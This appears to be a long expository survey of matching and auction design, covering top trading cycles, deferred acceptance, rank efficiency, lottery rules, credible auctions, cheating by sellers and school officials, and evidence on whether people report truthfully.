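To find a student's menu under top trading cycles (TTC), the organiser repeatedly carries out the closed chains that do not include her until none are left. The chain of pointing from any remaining school must then lead to her, because otherwise it would close without her. So whichever remaining school she points to, she completes a chain and gets that school. The remaining schools are her menu, and she receives her favourite of them.

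This is the ordinary procedure, except that the organiser carries out the student's chain as late as possible. The delay does not change the result because each student and school points to only one thing at a time, so closed chains cannot overlap, and a closed chain stays in place until the organiser carries it out.

| Student | Ranking | Menu under DA | DA gives | Menu under TTC | TTC gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
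| 1 | B, A, C | A, C | A | A, B, C | B |
| 2 | A, B, C | B, C | B | A, B, C | A |
| 3 | B, A, C | C | C | C | C |

Student 3's case shows why schools have to make the offers when the organiser works out a DA menu. If the other two students applied to schools without her, student 1 would get B, where student 3 has higher priority. But if student 3 then applied to B, student 1 would move to A and displace student 2, who would take B from student 3. When schools make the offers, student 2 gets B from the start.

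Student 3 could also help the others without hurting herself. If she listed C first, DA would give students 1 and 2 their first choices, and she would still get C. So although she cannot gain by lying under DA, her honesty can leave others worse off. Roth gives a similar example.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no small change to DA can reveal that it is strategy-proof in the way that delaying a chain does for TTC. Ordinary DA reads each student's list from the top down and keeps a single provisional assignment, so its record grows roughly in proportion to the number of students, n. Any procedure that also reads lists from the top, works out a student's menu along the way and then completes the whole DA assignment needs a record that grows with n². In some cases it must read nearly all of the other students' lists to find that student's menu and store nearly everything in them to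 finish the assignment.

### Rewarding eagerness

Immediate acceptance was meant to favour the students who want a school most. For the same reason, high schools in Taiwan deduct points from a student's exam score according to how low she ranks the school. Suppose that in the original example student 2 has 80 points at B, student 3 has 78, and the deduction for a second choice is 5. If student 2 truthfully ranks B second, her score drops to 75 and she loses the place to student 3. If she leaves A off her list, she keeps her 80 points and gets B.

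Eguchi (2026), in *The Limits of Rank-Dependent Priorities in School Choice*, asks whether a better design could avoid this. He lets the organiser adjust priorities in almost any way, even based on all students' rankings at once. For example, a school could give a student a bonus only if no other student ranks that school first. He requires that a student who has higher priority at a school than another student, and ranks it at least as high, stay ahead after the adjustment. The final assignment must also be stable under the adjusted priorities.

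Eguchi proves that any strategy-proof rule that meets these conditions always produces the same assignment as DA with the original priorities.

1. If such a rule ever differs from DA, an earlier theorem by Alva and Manjunath implies that in some case a student prefers her DA school to what the rule gives her.
2. Suppose she lists only that school. The rule must leave her without a place, or she would have gained by lying.
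3. By stability, the school must be full of students with higher adjusted priority. She ranks it first, so they must also have had higher original priority.
4. DA would still give her this school, so it would have no room for at least one of those students. That student must prefer her own DA school, because otherwise DA's result would not be stable. The rule has therefore treated her worse than DA would.
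5. The same argument applies to that student, and then to another, and never returns to anyone who has already shortened her list. Since the number of students is finite, this is impossible.

TTC is strategy-proof and can differ from DA, so it must violate one of the conditions. In the example, it gives B to student 1 instead of student 3. Both rank B first and student 3 has higher original priority, so no permitted adjustment could justify this.

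A district that accepts both conditions therefore has to choose between rewarding eagerness and making truthful reporting safe. If it rewards eagerness, some of the benefit will go to families who know how to report their preferences strategically. Eguchi cites a study of Wake County, North Carolina, in which applicants classified as strategically sophisticated were 9.6 percentage points more likely than others to get one of their preferred schools.

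### When both sides can misreport

So far, the schools have had fixed priorities, but a hospital that hires doctors has its own preferences and can misreport them. Roth proved that no procedure that always produces a stable result makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy for both doctors and hospitals.

To see why, suppose the students' rankings are the same as in the TTC example, but school B now ranks the students in the order 2, 1, 3. There are two stable assignments, and student 3 gets C in both. Students 1 and 2 prefer the one where student 1 gets B and student 2 gets A, while schools A and B prefer the one where student 1 gets A and student 2 gets B.

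Whichever assignment the procedure picks, somebody can gain by lying. If it picks the one the students prefer, A can claim to rank student 3 above student 2, and the only stable assignment then gives A its favourite, student 1. If it picks the one the schools prefer, student 1 can claim to rank the schools B, C, A, and the only stable assignment then gives her B.

Under deferred acceptance (DA), truthful reporting is the best strategy for the side that applies. Roth showed that the other side may gain by misreporting, but never by misreporting its first choice. He argued for giving individuals the incentive to be truthful, because institutions have less room to lie unnoticed. Colleges often rank students by grades or exam scores, and anti-discrimination law already requires that outsiders be able to examine the colleges' preferences.

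### How far down their lists people end up

Organisers often judge an assignment by how many people got one of their top choices. By that measure, DA can do badly. *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix* (2025) gives an example with n students and n schools where the students' ranks for the schools DA assigns them add up to n(n + 1)/2. Another assignment would give one student her second choice and everyone else their first. With ten students, the ranks add up to 55 under DA and 11 under the other assignment.

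Requiring Pareto efficiency would not rule out ranks that total 55. Every Pareto-efficient assignment results from serial dictatorship in some order, where the kth person to choose never gets anything worse than her kth choice. But the ranks can add up to 1 + 2 + … + n, which is 55 when n = 10.

Competition also strongly affects which choice students get. Gonczarowski and colleagues use their DA menus to re-derive a result about students and schools that rank each other at random. With n students and n schools, students get roughly their log n-th choice on average, but with one extra student, they get roughly their n/log n-th. For a thousand schools, these are about the 7th and the 145th choice. With the extra student, when schools make the offers, they stop once each of the other n students has one, which takes about n log n offers in all. The student whose menu the organiser is working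 out gets about log n of these offers, so she has few schools to choose from.

An organiser could instead choose the assignment with the lowest total rank, counting a first choice as 1, a second choice as 2, and so on. In a four-student example in *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), this rule gives the students their 3rd, 1st, 1st and 2nd choices, while deferred acceptance (DA) gives them their 2nd, 2nd, 4th and 3rd.

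Featherstone (2011), in *A rank-based refinement of ordinal efficiency*, calls an assignment *rank efficient* if no other assignment gives at least as many people their first choice, at least as many one of their first two choices, and so on, with a higher number in at least one of these counts. He proved that no strategy-proof rule always produces a rank efficient assignment.

| Person | Honest list | Gets |
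|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, S | S |
| 2 | P, Q, S | P |
| 3 | Q, R, S | Q |
| 4 | R, P | R |

The only rank-efficient result gives three people their first choice and person 1 her second, S. Suppose person 1 instead ranks S last by reporting P, Q, R, S. Person 2 ranks S third, so the rule gives S to person 2, and person 1 gains by getting P, her true first choice.

Featherstone also estimated how much students might lose under a strategy-proof rule. In 2011, Harvard Business School used random serial dictatorship to assign 900 students to 11 countries. If students had still reported honestly, a rank-efficient rule would have given about 120 more of them their first or second choice. That figure is an upper limit, because the rank-efficient rule would have given students a reason to lie.

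Teach for America, which places graduates in schools across the United States, gave up strategy-proofness to get assignments that teachers ranked higher overall. Its staff had been spending about a week each year looking by hand for exchanges that helped some teachers at the expense of others. In 2011 it adopted a program that maximises a score based on teachers' rankings. It expected little manipulation, since people apply only once and know little about which regions are popular.

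### A market in probabilities

An organiser who uses lotteries can treat people with the same preferences alike and also ask how strongly people prefer one item to another. Under random serial dictatorship, Ana, Ben and Cal each have a one-in-three chance of each post. If they judge a lottery by its average value, this one is worth 4⅓ to Ana, 3⅓ to Ben and 3⅔ to Cal. All three would do better if Cal took Y and Ana and Ben tossed a coin for X, which would raise the values to 4½ for Ana, 4 for Ben and 5 for Cal.

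Hylland and Zeckhauser give a nearly identical example and propose a *pseudomarket* to find such improvements. Everyone reports a value for each position and receives the same budget of artificial money, which is worthless elsewhere. The organiser sets a price for each position and uses each person's budget to buy the lottery that is best for her according to her report. A half chance of a position costs half its price. The organiser adjusts the prices until the chances bought for each position add up to its number of places, then draws the assignment from a lottery that gives each person the chances bought for her.

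If each person has a budget of 1, prices of 2 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z clear the market for the three posts. Cal buys Y outright, while Ana and Ben each buy a half chance of X and take Z, which is free, for the other half. Nobody envies anyone else's lottery, because everyone has the same budget and could have bought any of the lotteries.

With so few people, however, one person can move the prices. If Ana reports 6 for Y instead of 4, the market clears at 1.8 for X and 1.2 for Y. Cal can now buy only a 5/6 chance of Y, and Ben only a 5/9 chance of X. Ana gets the rest, a 4/9 chance of X and a 1/6 chance of Y, which is worth 4⅔ to her instead of the 4½ she would get by reporting truthfully.

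Immediate acceptance with a random order can produce the same improvement over random serial dictatorship. If Cal lists Y first and the others list X first, he gets Y and they have equal chances of X. None of them could gain by changing their list. By falsely ranking Y first, Cal has shown the organiser that he likes Y nearly as much as X, which he could not have shown with a truthful ranking.

This is the main welfare argument against insisting on strategy-proof rules, but it depends on people correctly guessing what others will do. *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice* (Eraslan, Fox and He, 2026) finds the evidence divided. Studies in Cambridge and Barcelona estimate that immediate acceptance serves students better than DA on average, but in Amsterdam, students' strategic mistakes make DA the better rule.

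Eraslan and colleagues also estimate how much a district could gain by asking students directly how strongly they prefer some schools to others, using preferences estimated for 898 students and 11 schools in Seattle. They compare several rules with a lottery based on rankings alone. Maximising welfare subject only to capacity raises the average student's welfare by as much as moving 5.3 percentage points of probability from her worst school to her best. If no student may prefer another's chances to her own, 79 per cent of that gain remains. The best pseudomarket results they found achieve only about 4 per cent of it.

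### Lotteries based on rankings

If people report only rankings, a random rule is strategy-proof when an honest report gives each person at least as good a chance as any other report of getting her first choice, one of her first two choices, and so on down her ranking. Random serial dictatorship meets this condition because reporting honestly is best for every order the organiser might draw.

It can still miss opportunities that are visible from the rankings alone. Manea (2009) describes a four-person example of this from Bogomolnaia and Moulin's *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (2001). In a similar example, two people rank four posts W, X, Y, Z and the other two rank them X, W, Z, Y. The table gives the chances of a person in the first pair.

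| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Better lottery | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Sometimes both people in the first pair choose before the others, and one of them takes X. At other times, someone in the second pair takes W. Everyone would be better off if the first pair traded its chance of X for the second pair's chance of W. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a lottery *ordinally efficient* if no other lottery is sure to make some people better off and no one worse off, however strong their preferences are.

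Their *probabilistic serial* rule always achieves this. It treats each item as a cake. Everyone eats at the same speed, always from her favourite remaining item, and the share she eats of an item becomes her probability of getting it. In the example, the first pair eats W while the second eats X, and then the first pair eats Y while the second eats Z, which gives the better lottery.

But people can gain by lying under this rule. Suppose Cal and Ana rank the posts X, Y, Z, and Dora ranks them Y, Z, X. If Cal is honest, he shares X with Ana, and by the time they finish it, Dora has eaten half of Y. All three then share the rest of Y, so Cal has a 1/2 chance of X and a 1/6 chance of Y, worth 3.83 to him. If he ranks Y above X, he gets half of Y and then shares what is left of X. This gives him a 1/2 chance of Y and a 1/4 chance of X, worth 4.

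Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that, in general, no rule can be both strategy-proof and ordinally efficient while giving the same chances to people who report the same ranking.

Truthful lotteries can also leave items unused when people find some items unacceptable. Suppose four people choose among X, Y and Z in random order. Person A would accept only X or, failing that, Z. B would accept only Y or else Z, and C and D would accept only Y or else X. In 4 of the 24 possible orders, A and B choose before C and D and take X and Y, so Z goes unused. In 4 other orders, A chooses last and finds both X and Z gone. A therefore has a one-in-six chance of getting nothing, even though she would accept Z and it has a one-in-six chance of going unused.

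Basteck and Ehlers (2026) show in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* that this much waste is unavoidable. Any strategy-proof rule that treats equals equally and always produces Pareto efficient final assignments must in some case leave both a person and an item she would accept unassigned, each with a probability of at least 1/6. With three items or four people, random serial dictatorship never exceeds that figure. To reduce this kind of waste in such a small market, an organiser would have to give up one of the other properties.

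### Large markets

Many of these gains from lying disappear when there are enough people. Suppose there are a thousand people like Cal, a thousand like Ana and a thousand like Dora, and a thousand copies of each post. If one of the Cals starts with Y under the probabilistic serial rule, he barely changes how long the posts last. X is gone by the time he has finished with Y, so he ends up with about a 2/3 chance of Y and a 1/3 chance of Z. This lottery, which is the same as Dora's, is worth 3.33 to him, less than the 3.83 he gets by being honest.

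Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026) explain the general principle in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*. As in Hammond's large economies, one person can barely affect the overall result, so a false report gets her the lottery meant for someone else. If nobody envies anyone else's lottery, she cannot gain much by lying. Azevedo and Budish (2019) used this argument to show that a rule is *strategy-proof in the large* if it ignores people's names and creates no envy. This means that the average gain from lying tends to zero as the number of participants grows, when the others' reports are independent draws from a fixed distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability.

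Some rules come even closer to strategy-proofness. Echenique and colleagues credit Kojima and Manea with proving in 2010 that, under the probabilistic serial rule, truthful reporting is exactly optimal for a person with given values if there are enough copies of each item, whatever the others report. The pseudomarket can behave similarly. In one of Hylland and Zeckhauser's examples, with three people and three positions, a person raises his utility from 53.3 to 55.0 by lying. But with 81 people and 27 places in each position, someone with the same preferences can only lose by lying.

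Size does not help immediate acceptance in the same way. Suppose A, B and C have a thousand places each, with ties broken by lot. Two thousand students rank them A, B, C, and another thousand rank them B, A, C. An honest student in the larger group has an equal chance of getting A or C. If she lists B first, she competes with a thousand others for a thousand places and is almost certain to get one. She may well envy the chances of the students who listed B first, and she can get nearly the same chances by copying their report.

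Echenique and colleagues extend the large-market argument to bundles, such as a student's rooms over four years. A person can gain little by lying if the others' reports, together with her honest one, are close to what the organiser expected. But the organiser has to know roughly how common each kind of preference is before designing the rule.

However, a lack of envy does not always remove the incentive to lie. A pseudomarket may have several sets of market-clearing prices. Eraslan and colleagues prove that if the organiser always chooses the set that gives the highest welfare, people may still gain by lying, even when there are very many participants.

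## Whether the announced rule is the one applied

The arguments for truthful reporting assume that the organiser applies the announced rule. A seller in a second-price auction can break that rule by adding a false bid. If the honest bids are 10 and 6, the higher bidder should pay 6 and gain 4, but an invented bid of 9.99 reduces her gain to 0.01. She sees only that she won and what she has to pay, so she cannot tell whether the 9.99 bid was real.

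A bidder who expects this should bid less than her value, as in a first-price auction. Such cheating has happened. Stamp dealers ran second-price auctions by mail for decades, and one in Connecticut admitted to the economist Lucking-Reiley that he had charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

### Bidding under suspicion

How far below her value a bidder should bid depends on how likely she thinks the seller is to cheat. Porter and Shoham (2004), in *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, assume that bidders know the probability P that the seller will cheat by charging the winner her full bid. If N bidders have independent values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a common upper limit, each does best to bid (N − 1)/(N − 1 + P) times her value when the others do the same.

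The case of two bidders shows why. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and the rival bids a fraction k of his value. A bid of b, up to k, then wins with probability b/k. If it wins, she pays b with probability P, and otherwise she pays the rival's bid, which averages b/2. A bidder with value v therefore makes an average profit of

(b/k) × (v − b(1 + P)/2),

which is largest at b = v/(1 + P). If the seller cheats half the time, she bids two thirds of her value.

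This suspicion costs honest sellers money. If bidders' values range from 0 to 100 and bidders think half of all sellers cheat, an honest seller with two bidders earns 22 on average instead of 33, and a dishonest one earns 44. With ten bidders, an honest seller loses only about 5 per cent.

Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested how real sellers and buyers behave. Each seller faced two buyers, with new partners in each of ten rounds. In one version, the announced rule was that the winner would pay the lower bid, but the seller saw both bids and could charge anything up to the winner's own bid. If all sellers charged the maximum, buyers should have bid half their values. They bid about 83 per cent of their values, compared with 74 per cent in a first-price auction and 101 per cent in a second-price auction where sellers could not change the price.

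Of the 48 sellers who could overcharge, 45 did so at least once, but only six always took the full amount. Dianat and Freer attribute this restraint to a dislike of breaking rules. When they gave sellers the same powers in further sessions but announced no pricing rule, sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap between the two bids, and buyers bid about as they did in the first-price auction. Announcing a rule thus restrained sellers somewhat even when nobody could enforce it, but not enough to make truthful bidding safe.

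### Credible auctions

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a mechanism *credible* if the organiser cannot gain from any deviation that no participant can detect. A bidder cannot detect a deviation if it has an *innocent explanation*, meaning that the announced rule would have produced exactly what she saw for some values of the other bidders. In their model, the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately and can misrepresent what the others have done. Each bidder learns only whether she won and what she must pay.

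The invented bid of 9.99 has an innocent explanation, so the second-price auction is not credible. The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows her own bid and would notice being charged any other price, so the seller can do no better than sell to the highest bidder.

Akbarpour and Li's main results concern auctions that maximize the seller's average revenue, which requires the right reserve price. They assume that bidders have independent private values drawn from the same distribution, that this distribution meets a regularity condition, and that only the winner pays. Under these assumptions, the first-price auction is the only credible sealed-bid format. The only credible strategy-proof format is the ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left. The second result also assumes that values come in discrete steps, and it leaves out some roundabout versions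 of the same auction.

| Format | Sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

No format has all three properties. For truthful bidding to be dominant, the winner's price has to depend on the other bids, and with sealed bids the seller knows all of them before he sets the price. The revelation principle is therefore a poor guide when the organiser might cheat. Replacing an ascending auction with its direct version, the sealed second-price auction, preserves the outcome only if the seller is honest.

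In an ascending auction, the seller has to decide whether to fake a bid before he knows how high the last bidder would go. Suppose values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 12, so that the best reserve price is 6. If the second-to-last bidder drops out at 7, the seller can sell for 7. If he fakes a bid to raise the price to 8, the last bidder, whose value lies between 7 and 12, stays in with probability 4/5, so the seller earns only 6.4 on average.

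Without a reserve price, a seller whose second-last bidder dropped out at 2 would earn 2 by being honest and 3.6 on average by faking bids up to 6. Even if the seller cheated this way, the last bidder's dominant strategy would still be to stay in until the price reached her value.

Akbarpour and Li use this fact to prove that the ascending auction is credible. If an undetectable deviation raised the seller's revenue, he could announce it as the rule and bidders would behave the same way. The original auction would then not have earned the most revenue, which contradicts the starting assumption.

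Auction houses sometimes fake bids. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, quote a newspaper report from 2000 that New York City let auctioneers make up bids as long as they stayed below an item's secret reserve price. Such bids cannot raise the price above the reserve, which the house would have demanded anyway.

The results also depend on what bidders know about the seller. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if only the seller knows what the object costs her, even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible, while an ascending auction can be. For example, suppose a seller whose cost is 4 has promised to refuse bids below 7. If the highest bid is 6, she will want to accept it, and a bidder who doesn't know her cost or her reserve can't tell that she has broken her promise.

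### Favouritism and error in school choice

School authorities do not collect revenue from the assignment, but officials may want to favour particular children. Sirguiado and Xie list several cases in *Credibility in School Choice* (2026). In Huaihua, China, an official arranged places in public primary schools for more than 200 ineligible pupils between 2017 and 2020. Prosecutors charged an official at a prestigious Chinese university with taking bribes to help more than 40 students gain admission or other favours. In Washington, D.C., school officials let seven politically connected families bypass the lottery in 2015, and the next chancellor bypassed it in 2017 to place his own daughter.

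Other departures from the rules were mistakes. A grading error in Boston affected more than 100 applicants to selective schools in 2019 and 2020, and in 2023 the city sent dozens more students wrong information about their eligibility. In Gothenburg, Sweden, a new computer system miscalculated distances to schools in 2020 and produced nearly 450 incorrect assignments.

Sirguiado and Xie adapt the definition of credibility to this setting. Students know every school's priorities and number of places, but not one another's rankings. An undetectable deviation must leave each student with an innocent explanation for the part of the assignment she sees and must make at least one student better off than the announced rule would.

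Take the earlier example in which schools A, B and C have one place each. A and C give students priority in the order 1, 2, 3, and B in the order 2, 3, 1. The authority has announced deferred acceptance (DA), but officials secretly let students 1 and 2 swap places.

| Student | Ranking | DA gives | Officials give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A | B |
| 2 | A, B, C | B | A |
| 3 | B, A, C | C | C |

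If students see only their own places, none of them can detect the swap. Students 1 and 2 have their first choices, which DA could have given them if the others had wanted different schools, and student 3 has the same place she would have under DA. If the authority publishes the whole assignment, student 3 sees student 1 at B, where she has higher priority. DA never produces such a result, so she knows that the authority did not follow the rule. No other student can tell, even with the full list.

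Sirguiado and Xie prove that DA is credible when every student sees the whole assignment. Any deviation that students couldn't detect would have to produce a stable assignment, and DA already gives every student the best place she can have in any stable assignment. No other rule that always produces stable assignments is credible, even with full disclosure.

Top trading cycles (TTC) is not credible even then. Suppose C's priority order is now 2, 1, 3 and student 2 ranks the schools A, C, B. Under TTC, student 1 trades her priority at A for student 2's priority at B, so student 1 gets B, student 2 gets A and student 3 gets C. Officials who want to help student 3 can instead assign her to B, student 1 to A and student 2 to C. Everyone can read the full list without noticing anything wrong, because student 1 will assume that student 2 wanted C and had no interest in a trade, and student 2 will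 assume that student 1 wanted A.

The comparison reverses when officials disclose less and students see only their own places. Neither rule is then credible in general, so Sirguiado and Xie call one rule *more credible* than another if the second allows an undetectable deviation in every case where the first does. By this standard, TTC is strictly more credible than DA. In the case where officials secretly swapped students 1 and 2, TTC would have openly given both their first choices. The only other assignment that students could have explained under TTC would have made those two worse off and helped nobody.

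That example also shows a weakness of the ranking, which treats a secret swap that hurts no one the same as a bribe that deprives another child of her place. The ranking also doesn't measure how many deviations a rule allows. Sirguiado and Xie believe that real systems are closer to showing students only their own places, and suggest that TTC may be preferable there if credibility is a concern. The case for TTC is weaker if an authority cares mainly about deviations that harm someone.

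DA is strictly more credible than immediate acceptance, whatever students see. Under immediate acceptance, a student who loses a place to someone with lower priority at a school she didn't list first can always suppose that the other student listed it earlier. These credibility rankings also hold when the authority limits the length of students' lists, as most authorities do, provided students can list at least two schools. But under such a limit, truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy in DA.

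### A rule wrongly described as truthful

An organiser can also apply the announced rule exactly and still mislead people about it. Google introduced the *generalised second-price auction* for search advertising in 2002. Advertisers bid an amount per click and get positions on the page in order of their bids, with the highest bidder at the top. For every click, each advertiser pays the next bid below their own. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) reports that these auctions brought in over 98 per cent of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005.

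Google's false claim mentioned earlier was about this auction. The company's advertising materials referred to Vickrey and "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory". Li (2017) observes in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that they appeared to imply that the auction was strategy-proof.

In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a click is worth 10 dollars to one advertiser, 4 to another and 2 to a third. The top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199. The table shows what the first advertiser would pay and gain per hour in each position if the other two bid truthfully, with the VCG payments for comparison.

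| Rule | Top position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised second-price | Pays 800, gains 1,200 | Pays 398, gains 1,592 |
| VCG | Pays 402, gains 1,598 | Pays 398, gains 1,592 |

An advertiser who truthfully bids 10 dollars wins the top position under both rules. In the generalised second-price auction, she would do better to bid 3 dollars and take the second position, which gets almost as many clicks at half the price per click. Under VCG, she pays the 4-dollar price only for the one extra click she takes from the second advertiser, so the top position is the better choice.

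The mistake is easy to make because an advertiser's own bid never sets the price of the position she gets. The auction therefore meets the first part of the menu condition, but it fails the second because a truthful bid may not get her the best item on her menu. An advertiser who tried a few bids might not discover the problem, because truthful bidding is sometimes best. For example, if the second position got only 100 clicks, she would gain 800 there and could do no better than to bid truthfully.

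### What disclosure and audits can verify

Publishing an auction's final price does little to expose an invented bid when there are several losing bidders, since each can believe that another placed it. Comparing bids works better. If the bidders who offered 10 and 6 know they were the only two, they can work out together that the price of 9.99 was false. Akbarpour and Li prove more generally that a credible mechanism stays credible when participants can share information in larger groups. They quote a 2017 trade report on online advertising auctioneers who raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. The practice lasted because neither the buyers nor the websites selling the space had all the data.

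Students 1 and 2 would also discover the deviation from TTC if they compared their rankings, because they would see that each had wanted to trade. Sirguiado and Xie cite Grigoryan and Möller, who measure how easy a rule is to audit using the smallest number of students who can detect a deviation by pooling what they know.

Many schools break ties between students by lottery, in which case publishing the assignment is not enough to make DA credible. If student 3 sees student 1 at B but doesn't know student 1's lottery number there, she cannot tell whether student 1 had the better claim. The authority also has to publish enough of the lottery results for students to check such cases. Students can then verify that the authority followed the numbers, but checking that it drew them fairly also requires someone to observe the draw or be able to reproduce it.

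An authority that wants to protect students' privacy can instead publish each school's *cutoff*, the lowest priority or score that won a place. Under DA, a student should get her favourite among the schools whose cutoffs she meets, and she can check this without seeing anyone else's place. But she has to trust the cutoff. If a school announces a cutoff of 80 and secretly admits a favoured applicant with 70, a rejected applicant with 75 will see nothing wrong.

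An auditor with all the rankings, priorities and lottery numbers can rerun any assignment rule and compare the results. This would reveal a secret swap but not errors in the data. Rerunning Gothenburg's assignment with the same wrong distances would produce the same wrong places, so the auditor has to check the distances too. A rerun also would not have revealed the problem with Google's claim, because the auction could follow its published rule exactly and still reward false bids. To check a claim that truthful reporting is the best strategy, someone has to examine the rule itself or rely on a proof like the one in Canetti and colleagues' cryptographic scheme.

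## Whether people report truthfully when truth is dominant

A dominant strategy protects people only if they use it, and evidence from inside and outside the laboratory shows that many people misreport even when truthful reporting is dominant. In the laboratory, experimenters can detect misreports because they set how much each participant is paid for each outcome, and so know her preferences. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to find cases where they know from another source what people want.

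### Second-price auctions

In 1987, Kagel, Harstad and Levin found that bidders in laboratory second-price auctions tended to bid more than the object was worth to them, and later experiments confirmed this. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer note in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment* that experimenters have also found misreporting in pivot mechanisms, which apply VCG payments to public decisions.

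Bidders in a second-price auction get little feedback that would teach them to stop overbidding. Suppose a bidder values an object at 40 and bids 50, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The extra 10 changes the result in only one auction out of ten, on average, and then costs her 5 on average. Her average profit per auction falls from 8 to 7.5. When she wins at a profit, she may credit the high bid, although a bid of 40 would have won at the same price.

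### Graduate programmes and medical residencies

Israeli graduate programmes in psychology have used a version of deferred acceptance (DA) since 2014. Applicants rank combinations of a programme and its terms, so funded and unfunded places at the same programme are separate entries. Funding is prestigious and comes with no obligations, and nobody publishes the lists. An applicant who ranks the unfunded place above the funded one, or lists only the unfunded one, is therefore almost certainly misreporting.

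Hassidim and colleagues examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them, or 19.5 per cent, applicants had left out a funded place or ranked it below the unfunded one. The first error appeared in 68 lists and the second in 73, including four lists that contained both. The organisers had told applicants in many ways that honest ranking was their best strategy.

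The true rate of misreporting may be much higher, since this test cannot detect, for instance, an applicant who ranks her favourite programme second. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, the published version of the study, reports survey evidence that other kinds of misreporting were also common.

American medical students have had much longer to get used to their matching system. For *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones (2016) surveyed 579 of them at 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their residency rankings but before they learned the results. Seventeen per cent said their list did not match their true order of preference.

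Only 5 per cent said they had chosen their list strategically. Two students said they had made a mistake, and 11 per cent gave other reasons, often a partner or a location. Many in the last group may have ranked honestly but taken "preferences" to mean only their professional ones. The 5 per cent are clearer evidence of misunderstanding. The matching algorithm makes special allowances, for example for couples, so it is not exactly strategy-proof, but simulations suggest that at most nine of more than 20,000 applicants a year could gain by misreporting.

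To check these answers, Rees-Jones asked students how happy and satisfied they expected to be at each of their top four residencies. These predictions matched the submitted order less closely among students who said they had misreported, which suggests that they had in fact done so.

Other questions produce much higher figures. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, surveyed third-year students at one medical school about their future lists. Of the 140 who replied, 63 per cent said that their perceived competitiveness would influence their lists at least moderately. These were intentions, and some students may have changed their minds before submitting their lists.

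### An experiment with parents

Earlier laboratory studies of school choice had used university students, although parents usually make the decision. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* reports the first such experiment with parents. The researchers recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England, and 216 students for comparison. Each participant competed with 17 others for 18 places at seven schools, and earned between £2 and £55 depending on how high the assigned school was in their true ranking.

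Participants ranked all seven schools once. For each school, they could see how many places it had, how many competitors had higher priority there and how many would earn more there than at any other school. They could not see anyone else's full preferences.

The parents formed three groups of 108, each with a different assignment rule. One group used DA. Another used *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, which runs DA, fixes the places at schools that rejected nobody, and repeats this for everyone else until no one is left. If everyone is honest, this gives each student a school at least as good as under DA. The third group used the rule that minimizes total rank and ignores priorities. Unlike DA, the other two rules sometimes reward lying.

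| | DA | Efficiency-adjusted DA | Lowest total rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the quiz on the procedure | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| Submitted their true ranking | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Changed their own result by misreporting | 13% | 27% | 47% |
| Gained by misreporting | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Average rank of assigned school if all were honest | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| Average rank with the submitted lists | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |

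Under deferred acceptance (DA), students reported truthfully about as often as parents. Among students offered the same payments as parents, 26 per cent submitted their true ranking, compared with 18 per cent of those offered half as much. The differences in truth-telling between the groups could be due to chance.

The three rules differed much more in the effects of misreporting. To measure these effects, the researchers replaced one participant's list with her true ranking and left all the others as submitted. About 18 per cent of the parents' misreports under DA changed the school the parent was assigned, compared with 38 per cent under efficiency-adjusted DA and 61 per cent under the third rule. Under DA, every such change gave the parent a worse school, as the theory requires, on average 2.4 places lower in her true ranking.

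Misreporting also removed much of the other two rules' advantage over DA. The rule with the lowest total rank would have beaten DA by about one place on average if everyone had been honest, but with the lists parents submitted, it beat DA by only half a place. The remaining advantage of efficiency-adjusted DA was too small to distinguish from chance.

Truth-telling rates range from 16 per cent to more than 90 per cent across laboratory studies of DA, so the figure of 26 per cent is not a general estimate. Participants in an earlier experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024) knew everyone's preferences and played 20 rounds; 44 per cent reported truthfully under DA and 67 per cent under the efficiency-adjusted rule.

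### Why people misreport

Some people may not realise that an honest ranking is their best strategy. The quiz in the parents' experiment does not rule this out, because its questions were about the procedure. The question on DA was whether a student who beats a rival for a school in the first round is certain to keep the place. A parent could answer that correctly without realising that honesty is best, and the instructions did not tell her so.

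Participants' mistakes in ranking *safe* schools are direct evidence of misunderstanding. A school is safe for a participant if it has enough places for her and everyone with higher priority, so under DA she is certain to get it by ranking it first. Among participants whose favourite school was safe, one parent in 24 and 16 of the 48 students ranked another school first under DA, giving up a certain place at their favourite.

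Most other misreports concerned schools that were harder to get into. About 60 per cent of those who misreported did not rank their favourite first. They commonly moved a popular school down, as if ranking it high would waste a place on the list. That would make sense under immediate acceptance, but not under DA.

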